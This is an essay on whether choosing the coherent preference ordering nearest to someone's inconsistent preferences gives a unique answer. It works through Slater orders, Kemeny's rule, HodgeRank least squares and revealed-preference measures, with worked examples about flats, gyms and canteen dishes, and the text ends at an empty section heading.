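# Can "as similar as possible" single out one coherent replacement for inconsistent values?

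## Why inconsistent values are replaced, and why similarity is needed

People often hold inconsistent preferences. Several proposals in ethics, welfare economics and AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people would want) replace these preferences with a consistent set and use that set as a guide. Consistency alone permits a very large number of replacements, so the proposals also require the replacement to be as similar as possible to the person's original preferences. If only one candidate meets both requirements, the person's own preferences determine the result, but if several do, somebody has to choose among them on other grounds.

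A woman is choosing a gym membership. The standard one costs $5 a week, but she would rather pay $7 for one that adds morning classes. The gym then offers her $1 off the $7 membership if she comes only in the evenings, and she accepts, although she loses the morning classes. She now pays $6 for evening access, when the $5 membership would have let her come at any time of day. When she compares those two directly, she immediately picks the $5 membership. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes a software assistant that shops this way for its user. According to Grace, the assistant wants to get a membership, get a better one and save money, but gives these wants different strengths in different comparisons.

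Suppose a friend has to sign the gym contract for her while she is away. The friend wants to serve her rather than impose their own taste, but whichever membership the friend chooses, she prefers another. What should the friend aim for?

### What coherence requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry defines a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "this person prefers X to Y", written X ≻ Y. Decision theorists usually judge a set of preferences against four axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.

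The completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare the loss of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda has a gap in their preferences. A gap differs from indifference, because an indifferent person has compared the two options and found them equal. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires complete preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms.

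Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. For example, a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. The gym-goer breaks this axiom, and people can do so without being very confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The first box beats the second on its red ball, the second beats the third on its green ball, and the third beats the first on its blue ball, while the other balls seem equally attractive in each comparison. A different color decides each comparison, and the resulting preferences form a cycle.

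The other two axioms concern lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Independence requires that mixing the same third option, at the same probability, into both sides of a comparison leaves the preference unchanged:

if X ≻ Y, then [p: X, 1−p: Z] ≻ [p: Y, 1−p: Z], for any Z and any p above zero.

Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. Continuity requires that if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

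A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies all four axioms has a utility function that extends to lotteries, with each lottery's utility equal to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, then a coin toss for one orange or three plums is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, and a person with those values should give up an apple for it. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility would not change any choice.

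### The money pump, and what it leaves open

The best-known argument for satisfying these axioms goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. She brings A to a dealer, who offers her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and 10 cents, then A for B and 10 cents. She accepts each offer and ends up with A again, 30 cents poorer. The dealer can repeat this for as long as her money lasts.

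The argument rests on two assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy spells out. The collector must be able to weigh stamps and money together, and she must always be willing to pay some amount for a stamp she prefers, however much she has already spent. Even if both hold, she can still avoid the loss by doing what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an intransitive person doing, which is to foresee the pump, settle on one option and stick to it. The collector might instead conclude that losing money this way is good, since she welcomed every trade. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) therefore says she will reform her preferences only if she responds to the loss rather than drawing this conclusion. She must also be able to notice the inconsistency, the likely loss must be big enough to bother about, and she must be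 able to change her own preferences.

Some writers extend the argument to all four axioms, claiming that anyone who does not maximise expected utility risks ending up worse off by her own standards than she needed to be. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem establishes this. That dispute doesn't affect the example of the friend at the gym, where the trouble comes from violating transitivity and arises without any dealer. Preferences that run in a circle don't help someone choose when all the options in the circle are available at once. This only partly supports the full transitivity axiom, because a person who knows which of five things she likes best can choose well without ranking the other four.

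Even if the inconsistency should be removed, the money pump argument doesn't show how. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with pizza toppings and points out that three toppings have six consistent orderings, any of which would stop the loss. Grace writes that the right way to correct one's own incoherent preferences is "not obviously well defined or existent", and that perhaps all one can say is that what a creature does will depend on its design. Grace also doubts that a truly incoherent creature's own values must lead it to want to reform, but assumes for the sake of argument that they do.

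Carlsmith objects that defenders of the money pump argument tend to present coherence as a gain with no loss. The person's circular preferences were her real preferences, and every way of breaking the circle requires giving one of them up. Carlsmith writes that there are "lots of different coherent agents you could become", and the offer of a dollar doesn't determine which one she should become. Promising her more utility doesn't help either, because she doesn't yet have a utility function to measure it. I find this persuasive as far as it goes. If every repair requires her to give up something she cares about, the friend has a reason to keep that loss small.

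### Why consistency is not enough

Almost any preferences or behaviour can pass a test of consistency. The economist Jason Collins, in *Rationality*, notes that a person with complete and transitive preferences could favour sums of money divisible by seven. Grace discusses a creature that lies twitching on the ground. One utility function assigns 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so the creature maximises that function.

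We can remove the gym-goer's inconsistency in the same way, by giving her a utility function that equals 1 if she rides a dolphin and 0 if she does not. Her new preferences satisfy all four axioms, and she is indifferent between the three memberships, so her preferences no longer form a circle. A friend who used this function to shop for her would be consistent but would not help her, because the function has no connection with anything she wanted.

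Grace expects real creatures to reform their values more modestly. One that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball will more probably settle on twelve than start wanting to ride a dolphin. The similarity criterion, which philosophers also call conservatism, turns this guess about what will happen into a requirement on what should happen.

### The criterion as a formula

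On the forum LessWrong, niplav gives the requirement a mathematical form:

f(G) = argmin d(C, G), over all C in K.

G is the original set of preferences. K is the collection of all preference sets that meet the chosen coherence standard, and C is any member of K. The distance measure d gives the distance between C and G as a number. "Argmin" means the members of K for which that number is smallest, so f(G) is a set with one or more members.

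The formula requires a measure of how far G is from C. niplav draws each option as a point and each preference as an arrow from the better option to the worse, then counts the arrows one must add or remove to turn G into C. The rationale is that a person should give up as few of her rankings as possible.

Suppose a man choosing dinner prefers curry to pasta and to soup, pasta to soup and to salad, and soup to salad, but also prefers salad to curry. The ordering curry, pasta, soup, salad keeps five of his six preferences and reverses only the one for salad over curry. Reversing a preference means removing it and adding its opposite, so the distance is 2. Each of the other 23 strict orderings reverses at least two preferences, so its distance is 4 or more. The formula therefore gives a single answer, which most people would probably have reached without it. If his preferences had been consistent,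 the nearest ordering would have been his own, at distance zero.

A single answer matters because someone has to act on it. If f(G) contains two orderings, then, as niplav observes, they rank some pair of options differently, and it is unclear which of the pair to pursue. There are five places where uniqueness could fail:

1. Two or more replacements could lie at exactly the same smallest distance from G under one measure.
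2. Different measures could favour different replacements. Counting arrows gives every comparison equal weight. The HodgeRank method instead gives each option a score, and chooses the scores so that their differences fit the stated strengths of preference with the smallest squared error.
3. The result could depend on how one describes the starting point. Grace notes that an incoherent creature's preferences cannot be consistent numbers attached to everything, and suggests that they might be pairwise comparisons, or rules that link situations to actions, or feelings about options combined with prohibitions.
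4. The result could depend on the coherence standard, and so on what K contains: strict orderings, orderings that allow ties, or expected-utility preferences over lotteries.
5. If a person mends her preferences one at a time, the order of the repairs could affect where she ends up. It need not. niplav offers a proof that one stepwise method, which first breaks every cycle by removing as few arrows as possible and then fills the gaps, returns the same set of orderings as the direct search.

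### Ignorance and indeterminacy

There are two possible reasons why the friend cannot tell which replacement is right. The gym-goer may have a settled view about what morning classes are worth to her and have misread the discount, in which case there is a correct answer that the friend does not know. Or there may be no correct answer, because nothing about her, including her feelings, habits and past thoughts, fixes what the classes are worth. *On the Possibility of Indeterminacy* (2003), a dissertation at New York University, calls a question indeterminate when it is unsettled "not merely epistemically, but metaphysically", as in the second case. Its example is the number of clouds in the sky, since the distribution of water droplets may settle that there are some clouds without settling how many.

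The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction among gaps in a person's preferences. Some gaps have exactly one resolution, a complete ranking that the person has yet to discover, typically because they have not reflected or lack some information. Others have several possible resolutions, and which one will come about is undetermined. Still others have no resolution, because the person cannot weigh the advantages on one side against those on the other.

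The distinction changes what the friend should do. Ignorance is a reason to ask her more questions, but under indeterminacy, more questions may well produce an answer that they helped to create. The friend will find it hard to tell which is the case, since she may sound equally sure either way. Some psychologists hold that people regularly construct their preferences when asked for them, influenced by how the question is put. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a related claim about deliberation, that a person deciding between reasons assigns them their weights rather than discovering them.

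The friend also can't tell the difference from the formula. A tie may only mean that G leaves something out, such as how strongly she holds each preference, and a fuller description might break it. If a single ordering is nearest, it is nearest by a particular measure. Unless something about her makes that measure the right one, there may be no correct answer, even though the calculation gives one.

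Some comparisons can be indeterminate while others are not. According to *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, "heavier than" did not determinately mean either "has more mass than" or "has more weight than" before physicists distinguished mass from weight. If an object on the moon had more mass but less weight than an object on earth, there was no fact about which was heavier. But when the object with more mass also had more weight, people could answer correctly without the distinction. Similarly, if all the candidate replacements put the $5 membership above the $6 one, the friend can rule out the $6 membership without deciding which replacement is correct.

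## A preference cycle over three options

A woman is choosing between three flats, a, b and c. She compares them two at a time and prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. She is sure of each answer, but no ranking of the flats fits all three preferences. Such a cycle requires at least three options, so this is the simplest case for testing the similarity criterion.

### Counting reversals

Three flats have six strict orderings. None of them can contain all three of her preferences, so each ordering reverses at least one:

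| Ordering | Preferences it reverses | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | c over a | 1 |
| b, c, a | a over b | 1 |
| c, a, b | b over c | 1 |
| a, c, b | b over c, c over a | 2 |
| b, a, c | a over b, c over a | 2 |
| c, b, a | a over b, b over c | 2 |

The nearest orderings are a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Each flat comes first in one of them, so the criterion doesn't determine which flat to rent. It does imply that if a comes first, b should come second, because a-c-b is farther from her preferences than a-b-c.

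This is an old problem in experiments where a subject judges objects two at a time. *Ordres à distance minimum d'un tournoi et graphes partiels sans circuits maximaux* (Bermond, 1972) explains that Slater and others proposed measuring the inconsistency of such judgements by the smallest number that must be reversed to get an ordering. The orderings that reach this minimum are now called Slater orders, and a complete set of strict preferences is called a tournament, because it resembles the results of a competition where everyone plays everyone else once. niplav's count of added and removed arrows picks out the same orderings, with every distance doubled. *Rankability and Linear Ordering Problem* (2022) calls the list of how many orderings need no reversals, one reversal, two, and so on the "Slater spectrum". The criterion has a single answer only when the first nonzero number in this list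 is 1. For the three flats the spectrum is 0, 3, 3, 0, so three orderings tie for closest.

A closely related rule, which Kemeny proposed in 1959, starts from several complete rankings. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) defines it as finding the ordering with the fewest disagreements, counting one disagreement each time the ordering and a ranking put a pair of options in opposite order. The rankings usually belong to voters, but Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, point out that one person who judges by several criteria can face the same difficulty. Suppose the woman ranks the flats a-b-c on rent, b-c-a on size and c-a-b on the journey to work, and prefers whichever of two flats does better on more criteria. She then has the cycle above. The ordering a-b-c has 0, 2 and 2 disagreements with her three rankings, for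 a total of 4. The orderings b-c-a and c-a-b also score 4, and the remaining three score 5. This agrees with a general result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) that Kemeny's orderings are the Slater orders when every majority has the same margin. In this example they are also her three single-criterion rankings, so picking one means letting rent, size or the journey decide everything.

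Some sets of criteria cannot produce a tie. Suppose the flats differ only in their distance from the city centre, and each criterion has a preferred distance and ranks flats lower the further they are from it on either side. Such rankings are called single-peaked, and according to *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023), an odd number of them always has exactly one nearest ordering.

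### Why no even-handed rule can pick one

No distance measure can break the tie if the rule that uses it treats the options alike, meaning that renaming the options changes the answer only by the same renaming.

1. Rename a as b, b as c, and c as a. The preference for a over b becomes a preference for b over c. Likewise b over c becomes c over a, and c over a becomes a over b. These are the three preferences she started with.
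2. Since the rule has received the same preferences, it must return the same ordering as before.
3. Since the rule treats the options alike, it must also return the earlier ordering with the names changed.
4. The ordering would therefore have to survive the renaming, and no strict ordering does. Renaming turns a-b-c into b-c-a, for example, and it always puts a different flat on top.

The argument does not use distance, so it applies to every procedure that works from these three preferences and ignores the names of the flats. Such a procedure can still return a set of orderings, or complete indifference, which is the only ordering with ties that the renaming leaves unchanged. However, counting arrow changes does not select complete indifference. If a pair of opposite arrows represents indifference, as in niplav's graphs, complete indifference and every ordering with a partial tie are three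 changes away from the cycle, while the three nearest strict orderings are only two changes away. Allowing ties in the coherence standard therefore does not change the answer.

A rule can return one strict ordering if it receives more information, such as the strength of each preference or the order in which she viewed the flats. The renaming in the first step would then change the rule's input. Rolling a die would also produce an ordering, and would be fair to all three flats. In each case, the rule's designer has decided what should count, and that decision doesn't follow from the three preferences.

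The same can happen with larger cycles. Bermond considers an odd number of options arranged in a circle. With five, each option beats the next two clockwise. Any ordering must reverse at least three of these preferences, and five orderings reverse exactly three. Each of the five lists the options clockwise from a different starting point, so every option comes first in one of them.

But an inconsistency need not produce a tie. There are 64 possible patterns of complete strict preferences over four options. Of these, 24 are already orderings, and another 24 have the same shape as the dinner preferences in the previous section, where reversing a single preference gives the only nearest ordering. In the other 16, a quarter of the total, three options form a cycle and the fourth ranks above or below all of them, so three orderings tie for nearest.

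### Stacked cycles

Now let the woman choose among thirty flats, three in each of ten districts. Within each district her preferences form a cycle. She also ranks the districts, and prefers every flat in a higher-ranked district to every flat in a lower-ranked one. The number of nearest orderings follows from three observations, which hold for any number n of districts.

- Every cycle needs at least one reversal. No two cycles share a comparison, so every ordering makes at least n reversals.
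- An ordering that keeps the districts in their places, and uses one of the three nearest orderings within each, makes exactly n reversals. The smallest possible number is therefore n.
- An ordering with only n reversals has to use one in each cycle and has none left for comparisons between districts. So it must keep the districts in their places and use one of the three nearest orderings in each.

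The choice in each district is independent of the others, so n districts have 3ⁿ nearest orderings. For ten districts, that is 59,049.

All 59,049 orderings agree on most pairs of flats. Thirty flats make 435 pairs, and the orderings all rank the 405 pairs that involve two districts the same way. Any two of these nearest orderings differ on at most two pairs per district, or 20 in all. *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021) gives a method for computing this largest disagreement without listing the orderings, which is useful when there are so many. A friend acting for the woman could rule out 27 of the flats at once, but could not choose among the three in the best district.

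*Covering relations, closest orderings and hamiltonian bypaths in tournaments* (1991) proves a more general result, which implies that a flat never comes first in a nearest ordering if she prefers some other flat both to it and to every flat it beats. This rules out none of the flats in a plain three-way cycle.

The nearest orderings also disagree about how to rank the districts if the districts themselves form a cycle. Suppose there are nine flats in three districts, and she prefers every flat in the first district to every flat in the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. By Bermond's calculation, an ordering must reverse at least 12 of her preferences. An ordering can reverse exactly 12 by breaking the cycle of districts at any one of three places, which reverses nine preferences, and reversing one preference within each district. That gives at least 3 × 27 = 81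 nearest orderings, and each flat comes first in some of them.

In a Slater order, the person must originally have preferred each option to the one directly below it, since otherwise swapping the two would save a reversal. Bermond credits this result to Remage and Thompson. A ranking with this property is called a Hamiltonian path. *Slater orders and Hamiltonian paths of tournaments* (2000) uses the largest possible number of such paths as an upper bound on the number of Slater orders, and gets a lower bound from special tournaments. In the stack of districts, every Hamiltonian path is a Slater order. For tournaments in general, the upper bound allows for a great many Slater orders. If a coin toss decides each comparison, a given ranking of n options is a Hamiltonian path with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so a random tournament has n!/2ⁿ⁻¹ of them on average. For thirty options, that is about 5 ×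 10²³.

Ties are common in real ranking data too. Anderson, Tat and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a Ranking Problem Library (RPLIB) from a data-oriented perspective*, report that 98% of 50 standard economic datasets have more than one optimal ranking, though the older library that held them stored only one for each. For one set of 65 college basketball teams, they list 1,095 optimal rankings. These data are not one person's preferences, and gaps in them probably explain many of the ties, since most of the basketball teams never played each other. The ties also vary in where they fall. The optimal rankings for the 2002 basketball season largely agreed about the best teams and differed lower down, which someone who needs only the best option can ignore. Those for 2008 differed more at the top.

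### Adding strengths of preference

Suppose the woman can rate the strength of each preference on a common scale. She prefers a to b by 5, b to c by 2, and c to a by 1. The renaming argument no longer applies, because renaming the options would change which preference has which strength.

The simplest way to use the strengths is to choose the ordering that reverses the least total strength. The ordering a-b-c reverses only the preference for c over a, which has strength 1. The totals for the others are 2 (c-a-b), 3 (a-c-b), 5 (b-c-a), 6 (b-a-c) and 7 (c-b-a), so a-b-c is the single nearest ordering. In a three-way cycle this rule always reverses the weakest preference, so it leaves a tie only when two or more preferences are equally weakest. Kemeny's rule does the same calculation for voters, with the size of each majority as the strength.

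HodgeRank, the least-squares method of Jiang and colleagues, instead chooses the scores s_a, s_b and s_c that make

(s_a − s_b − 5)² + (s_b − s_c − 2)² + (s_c − s_a − 1)²

as small as possible. When someone has compared every pair once, the solution is easy to compute. Add the strengths by which an option wins, subtract those by which it loses, and divide by the number of options:

- a wins by 5 and loses by 1, so s_a = 4/3.
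- b wins by 2 and loses by 5, so s_b = −1.
- c wins by 1 and loses by 2, so s_c = −1/3.

The resulting ordering is a-c-b. Both rules return a single answer and both put a first, but they disagree about b and c.

They differ because least squares also uses what her other answers imply. She prefers c to a by 1 and a to b by 5, which together imply a preference for c over b by 6. Her direct answer was b over c by 2. With three options, least squares gives the direct answer twice the weight of the implied one, so it puts c above b by (6 − 2 × 2)/3 = 2/3. The rule that reverses the least strength does not use implied preferences and keeps b over c.

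The result for b and c is also delicate. The best scores leave a squared error of 21⅓, while any scores that rank b above c leave more than 22. If her preference for a over b had strength 2.5 instead of 5, least squares would return a-b-c as well, even though the three strengths would be in the same order. The friend therefore needs to know that the sizes of the strengths are meaningful, not only which preferences are stronger.

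Which rule is more faithful to her depends on whether her answers report underlying values. If she has settled values and reports them imperfectly, the implied preferences are further evidence about those values, and averaging is a sensible way to reduce error. If she has only these three preferences, the method has no hidden scores to estimate, and it is hard to see why a strong preference for a over b should count against her stated preference for b over c.

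### Why least squares has one solution

Geometry explains why least squares gives only one answer. Her three strengths are the coordinates of a point in space, (5, 2, 1). For any set of scores, the three differences s_a − s_b, s_b − s_c and s_c − s_a add up to zero, so they give a point on the plane where the coordinates add up to zero. Least squares gives the point on that plane nearest to (5, 2, 1), and there is exactly one, at the foot of the perpendicular. Her strengths add up to 8, so subtracting 8/3 from each gives this point, (7/3, −2/3, −5/3). The differences fix the scores except for an added constant, and requiring the scores to add up to zero removes it. Strict orderings, however, are separate objects with nothing in between, and several of them can be equally near.

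In the original cycle without strengths, each preference counts as 1, so the starting point is (1, 1, 1). The perpendicular from there meets the plane at (0, 0, 0), so all three flats get the same score. The renaming argument gives the same result, because least squares treats the options alike and always returns one set of scores, and only equal scores stay the same under the renaming. In the stack of ten districts, least squares returns a single ordering, with the districts in order and the three flats in each district tied.

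Calling her indifferent is a substantive claim, though. If she were indifferent between a and b, a small discount on b would make her prefer b to a. She has said that she prefers a, and nothing in the cycle suggests that a few euros would change her mind.

The uniqueness depends on squaring the errors. If the method minimised the sum of their absolute values instead, all six orderings would tie. Her strengths total 8 and the differences between scores total 0, so the errors always total 8, and the sum of their absolute values is at least 8. Any scores whose differences do not exceed her stated strengths reach that minimum, and such scores exist for every ordering. For example, scores of 0.3 for c, 0 for b and −0.3 for a rank the flats c-b-a and give errors of 5.3, 2.3 and 0.4, which total 8. Squaring has advantages in statistics, but nothing in the woman's preferences requires it.

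### The part that least squares leaves out

Jiang and colleagues designed HodgeRank for large sets of ratings in which most people have rated only a few items. It splits the stated strengths into a part that comes from scores and a part that forms cycles. The cyclic part divides again into cycles around three options and longer cycles that do not break down into three-option ones. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" and say that if it is large, no reasonable overall ranking exists.

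For the three flats, the squares of her strengths add up to 25 + 4 + 1 = 30, and the circular part accounts for 21⅓ of that, or 71%. So HodgeRank returns a unique ordering along with strong evidence against relying on it. Jiang and colleagues also stress that cycles may be a real feature of the data rather than errors. They give a milder example in which food critics can't agree on an order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them, like the ranking of flats by district.

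Changing a scale can break a tie. niplav describes three voters who each score two of three options, so that the scores form a cycle with equal margins and HodgeRank gives every option 0. If the first voter, who scored a at 4 and b at 3, instead reports 5 for a, 3 for b and 1 for c, the results become 1, 0 and −1, which matches that voter's order. When one person combines several criteria, a criterion that happens to be scored over a wider range of numbers has the same advantage.

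Aird and Shovelain proposed a continuous version of the idea in 2020, which niplav summarises. They treat each combination of, say, wealth and security as a point on a map, with an arrow showing the change the person would like. If the arrows come from a utility function, they point uphill on a landscape whose height is utility, and nobody can follow them back to the starting point. Inconsistent preferences can make the arrows swirl, a property mathematicians call curl. Aird and Shovelain outline how a Helmholtz decomposition, a standard tool in physics, can separate the uphill part from the swirling part, and niplav notes that this closely resembles HodgeRank. Here too, the answer is unique only once someone has decided how the arrows behave at the edge of the map and how large a step in wealth counts as the same length as a step in security.

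### Gaps, computation and consistent parts

The flat-hunter had compared every pair, but most people have not, and missing comparisons make the number of nearest orderings much larger. niplav proves that when a person has no preferences at all over n options, all n! strict orderings are equally near, because each one requires adding exactly one arrow for every pair. A single preference among three options, a over b, leaves three nearest orderings, since c can go anywhere. niplav's earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, gives an example with seven options and seven preferences that has 49 nearest orderings out of 5,040. Five of the options form a cycle, and each of the 49 orderings breaks it at one link. One particular link is broken in 29 of them, only because breaking it there allows more possible positions for the two options outside the cycle. A friend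 who drew one of the 49 at random would therefore sacrifice that preference more often than the others, regardless of how much the person cares about it.

niplav also went through every possible pattern of arrows over as many as five options. Leaving aside arrows from an option to itself, 28% of the patterns over three options have a single nearest ordering, 16% of those over four, and 10% of those over five. niplav conjectures that the average number of nearest orderings grows without limit as options are added, but tried to prove this and could not. Most of these patterns contain gaps or pairs of opposite arrows. Among complete strict preferences over three or four options, three quarters of the patterns have a single nearest ordering.

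niplav shows that finding a nearest ordering is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. The proof uses the fact that when the preferences form a tournament, the orderings with the fewest changed arrows are the Slater orders, which were already known to be NP-hard to find. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) shows that deciding whether a given option comes first in some nearest ordering is as hard as any problem that can be solved quickly given correct answers to many NP questions, all asked at once.

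This is not a serious obstacle for small numbers of options. Bermond gives an algorithm that takes roughly n × 2ⁿ⁻² steps, which is about 8 billion for thirty flats. A computer can easily handle that many, but a hundred options would take about 3 × 10³¹ steps. *Maps of Tournaments* (2026) computes Slater winners with a standard optimisation program. HodgeRank needs only about n³ steps. Its speed is a practical reason to choose it, but hardly a reason to think its answer is closer to what a person values.

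Another worry is that the nearest ordering may reverse a preference that seemed sound. Suppose a man choosing a holiday prefers Dublin to Crete. He also prefers Crete to both Athens and Bruges, prefers each of those to Dublin, and has never compared Athens with Bruges. His preference for Dublin over Crete belongs to two cycles, one through Athens and one through Bruges. Reversing it breaks both, so the nearest orderings are Crete, Athens, Bruges, Dublin and Crete, Bruges, Athens, Dublin. niplav uses a graph of this shape to show that the rule can fail to preserve a maximal consistent part, meaning a set of options that the person ranks consistently but would no longer rank consistently if any other option were added. Dublin and Crete form such a part. Whether the reversal is a fault depends on the man. Two separate chains of preferences count against ranking Dublin above Crete, but that may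 be the comparison he is surest of, and the rule counts how many preferences are reversed without considering how sure he is of each.

HodgeRank can also reverse consistent parts, and in niplav's tests on small graphs it did so more often on average. niplav conjectures that in large graphs the nearest orderings preserve almost none of the maximal consistent parts. But niplav proves that when a person strictly prefers everything in one group to everything outside it, every nearest ordering keeps the group on top. niplav also conjectures that HodgeRank does the same, and checked this for all graphs with at most five options and for random samples with up to thirteen.

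One could instead ask for a list of orderings in which each maximal consistent part survives at least once. Using the stack of n three-way cycles, niplav proves that the length of such a list can grow exponentially. A maximal consistent part contains exactly one preference from each cycle, so there are 3ⁿ of these parts. An ordering can keep only two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it contains at most 2ⁿ of the parts. The list therefore needs at least 3ⁿ/2ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ orderings, or at least 58 for ten cycles. In this example, one can still describe the list briefly by stating the options for each district separately, without writing out the combinations. niplav suspects that some other patterns of preference do not allow this shortcut, but has not found an example.

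## Finding a person's welfare ranking from inconsistent choices

The woman looking for a flat stated her preferences, but economists more often have only a record of what someone chose. They traditionally infer that a person who takes x when y was available prefers x to y. They call this revealed preference, and use the resulting ranking to judge whether a policy would make the person better off. If no single ranking explains all the choices, one can apply the similarity criterion to behaviour and look for the ranking that fits the choices best. But people choose from menus of different sizes, and it is unclear how much a choice from a large menu should count.

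### Two measures of fit

A man eats in a canteen on six days, and the dishes on offer vary:

| Dishes on offer | What he takes | Number of days |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | d | 1 |
| a, d | a | 2 |
| a, b | b | 2 |
| b, c | c | 1 |

No ranking explains all six choices, because he took d once and a twice when both were available.

In 1985 Houtman and Maks proposed discarding the fewest observations needed for one ranking to explain the rest. Here, discarding the day with four dishes is enough. The other five choices put c over b, b over a, and a over d, so the ranking is c-b-a-d. This answer is unique, because keeping that day would mean discarding both days on which he took a over d.

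Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose the swaps index instead. For each observation, it counts the available options that a ranking places above the chosen one. These are the options that would have to change places with the chosen one to make the choice correct. The best ranking P is the one that minimises

Σ f(A, y) × (number of options in A that P places above y),

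where f(A, y) is the share of observations in which the person faced menu A and took y. For the canteen it is simpler to count days than shares. The ranking c-b-a-d puts three dishes above d on the day with four dishes, so it needs three swaps. The ranking d-c-b-a fits that day perfectly and needs one swap on each of the two days when he took a over d, for a total of two.

No other ranking needs only two swaps. If d is above a, those two days require two swaps, so to need no more, the ranking must fit every other choice, and only d-c-b-a does. If a is above d, the day with four dishes requires at least one swap. Putting a above b would then add two more, for the days he took b. Putting b above a also puts b above d, which adds a second swap. Adding c then requires a third wherever it goes, because it must be above d or below b.

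Each measure therefore gives a single answer, but Houtman and Maks's measure ranks d last and the swaps index ranks it first. Both put the other three dishes in the same order. If the canteen could keep only one dish for this man, an economist would keep c using Houtman and Maks's measure and d using the swaps index.

The two measures disagree only because of the large menu. In a menu of two, at most one option can rank above the chosen one, so a mistaken choice adds one to each measure. If all the menus had two options, both measures would count reversals, as in the previous section.

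### How often the answer is unique

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that almost every possible set of choices has a unique swaps ranking. Two rankings tie only if the frequencies f(A, y) satisfy a linear equation, and the solutions to that equation form a flat slice with no volume in the space of all possible frequencies. There are finitely many pairs of rankings, so all the slices together have no volume either. The same argument works for Houtman and Maks's measure, because any two rankings disagree about some pair of options and so fit choices from that pair differently.

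This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it treats frequencies as quantities that can take any value, while real records contain a limited number of choices. Suppose the man is offered a and d on a seventh day and takes a again. Now d-c-b-a needs three swaps, as do c-b-a-d, b-a-d-c and a-d-c-b. These four rankings tie, and each dish comes first in one of them. If he takes a over d on an eighth day, d-c-b-a drops out, but the other three remain tied however often he repeats that choice. Houtman and Maks's measure gives c-b-a-d throughout.

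Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge that ties no longer have zero measure when each menu is observed exactly once, but add that ties become rare as the number of options grows. Rich data also help single out a ranking. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) applies Houtman and Maks's method to 138 experimental subjects, using data from 50 of the 63 possible menus of six options. By the paper's threshold, 100 of the subjects came close to maximising a single ranking, and their choices narrowed down that ranking sharply. In simulated data used for comparison, an average of 2.70 rankings tied for best.

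### What the axioms settle

Apesteguia and Ballester defend the swaps index by listing seven properties that a measure of inconsistency should have and proving that only the swaps index and rescaled versions of it have them all.

- Continuity: a small change in the data never makes the score jump.
- Rationality: the score is zero exactly when one ranking explains every choice.
- Concavity: pooling two sets of choices never gives a lower score than the weighted average of their separate scores.
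- Piecewise linearity: the possible data sets divide into as many regions as there are rankings, and within each region the score is linear, so that inconsistencies add up.
- Ordinal consistency: the score for a small number of mistakes from a menu does not depend on how the person ranks options outside that menu.
- Neutrality: renaming the options does not change the score.
- Disjoint composition: a few mistaken choices of y from a large menu count as much as the same number of choices of y from each of two smaller menus, which share only y and together contain everything in the large one.

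Houtman and Maks's measure has all the properties except disjoint composition. Apesteguia and Ballester also give axioms that only this measure satisfies. Under those axioms, a mistake from the large menu counts as much as the worse of the two smaller mistakes, whereas disjoint composition adds the two.

Disjoint composition decides the canteen case by letting us replace the man's choice of d from four dishes with separate choices of d over a, d over b and d over c. His record then has eight choices, all from menus of two, and both measures give the ranking d-c-b-a. Someone who accepts the replacement has already accepted the swaps index's answer, and someone who thinks the man made one mistake that day has a reason to reject the replacement. The axiom therefore largely restates the dispute, though it makes it more precise by showing that the two sides can agree about everything else on the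 list.

Apesteguia and Ballester defend the axiom by arguing that welfare economics builds on comparisons between two options, so a measure of lost welfare should too, and that pairs are convenient to work with. They add an example of a person who chooses consistently except once. Taking the worst of ten options seems worse than taking the second best. The swaps index counts nine swaps in the first case and one in the second, while Houtman and Maks's measure discards one observation in both.

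This is a good reason to consider how bad a mistake was, but the number of better options is a crude measure of that. Suppose the canteen serves c in both white and blue bowls, and the man does not care about the color. If c is better than d, the second bowl adds one to the number of better options he passes over by taking d, although he loses nothing more. Apesteguia and Ballester describe more general indices that give different swaps different weights. One drops neutrality, so the weight can depend on which two options change places, and another drops ordinal consistency, so it can depend on their positions in the ranking. Either could give a trivial difference a small weight, but the analyst has to supply the weights from information that is not in the choices.

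### How people make mistakes

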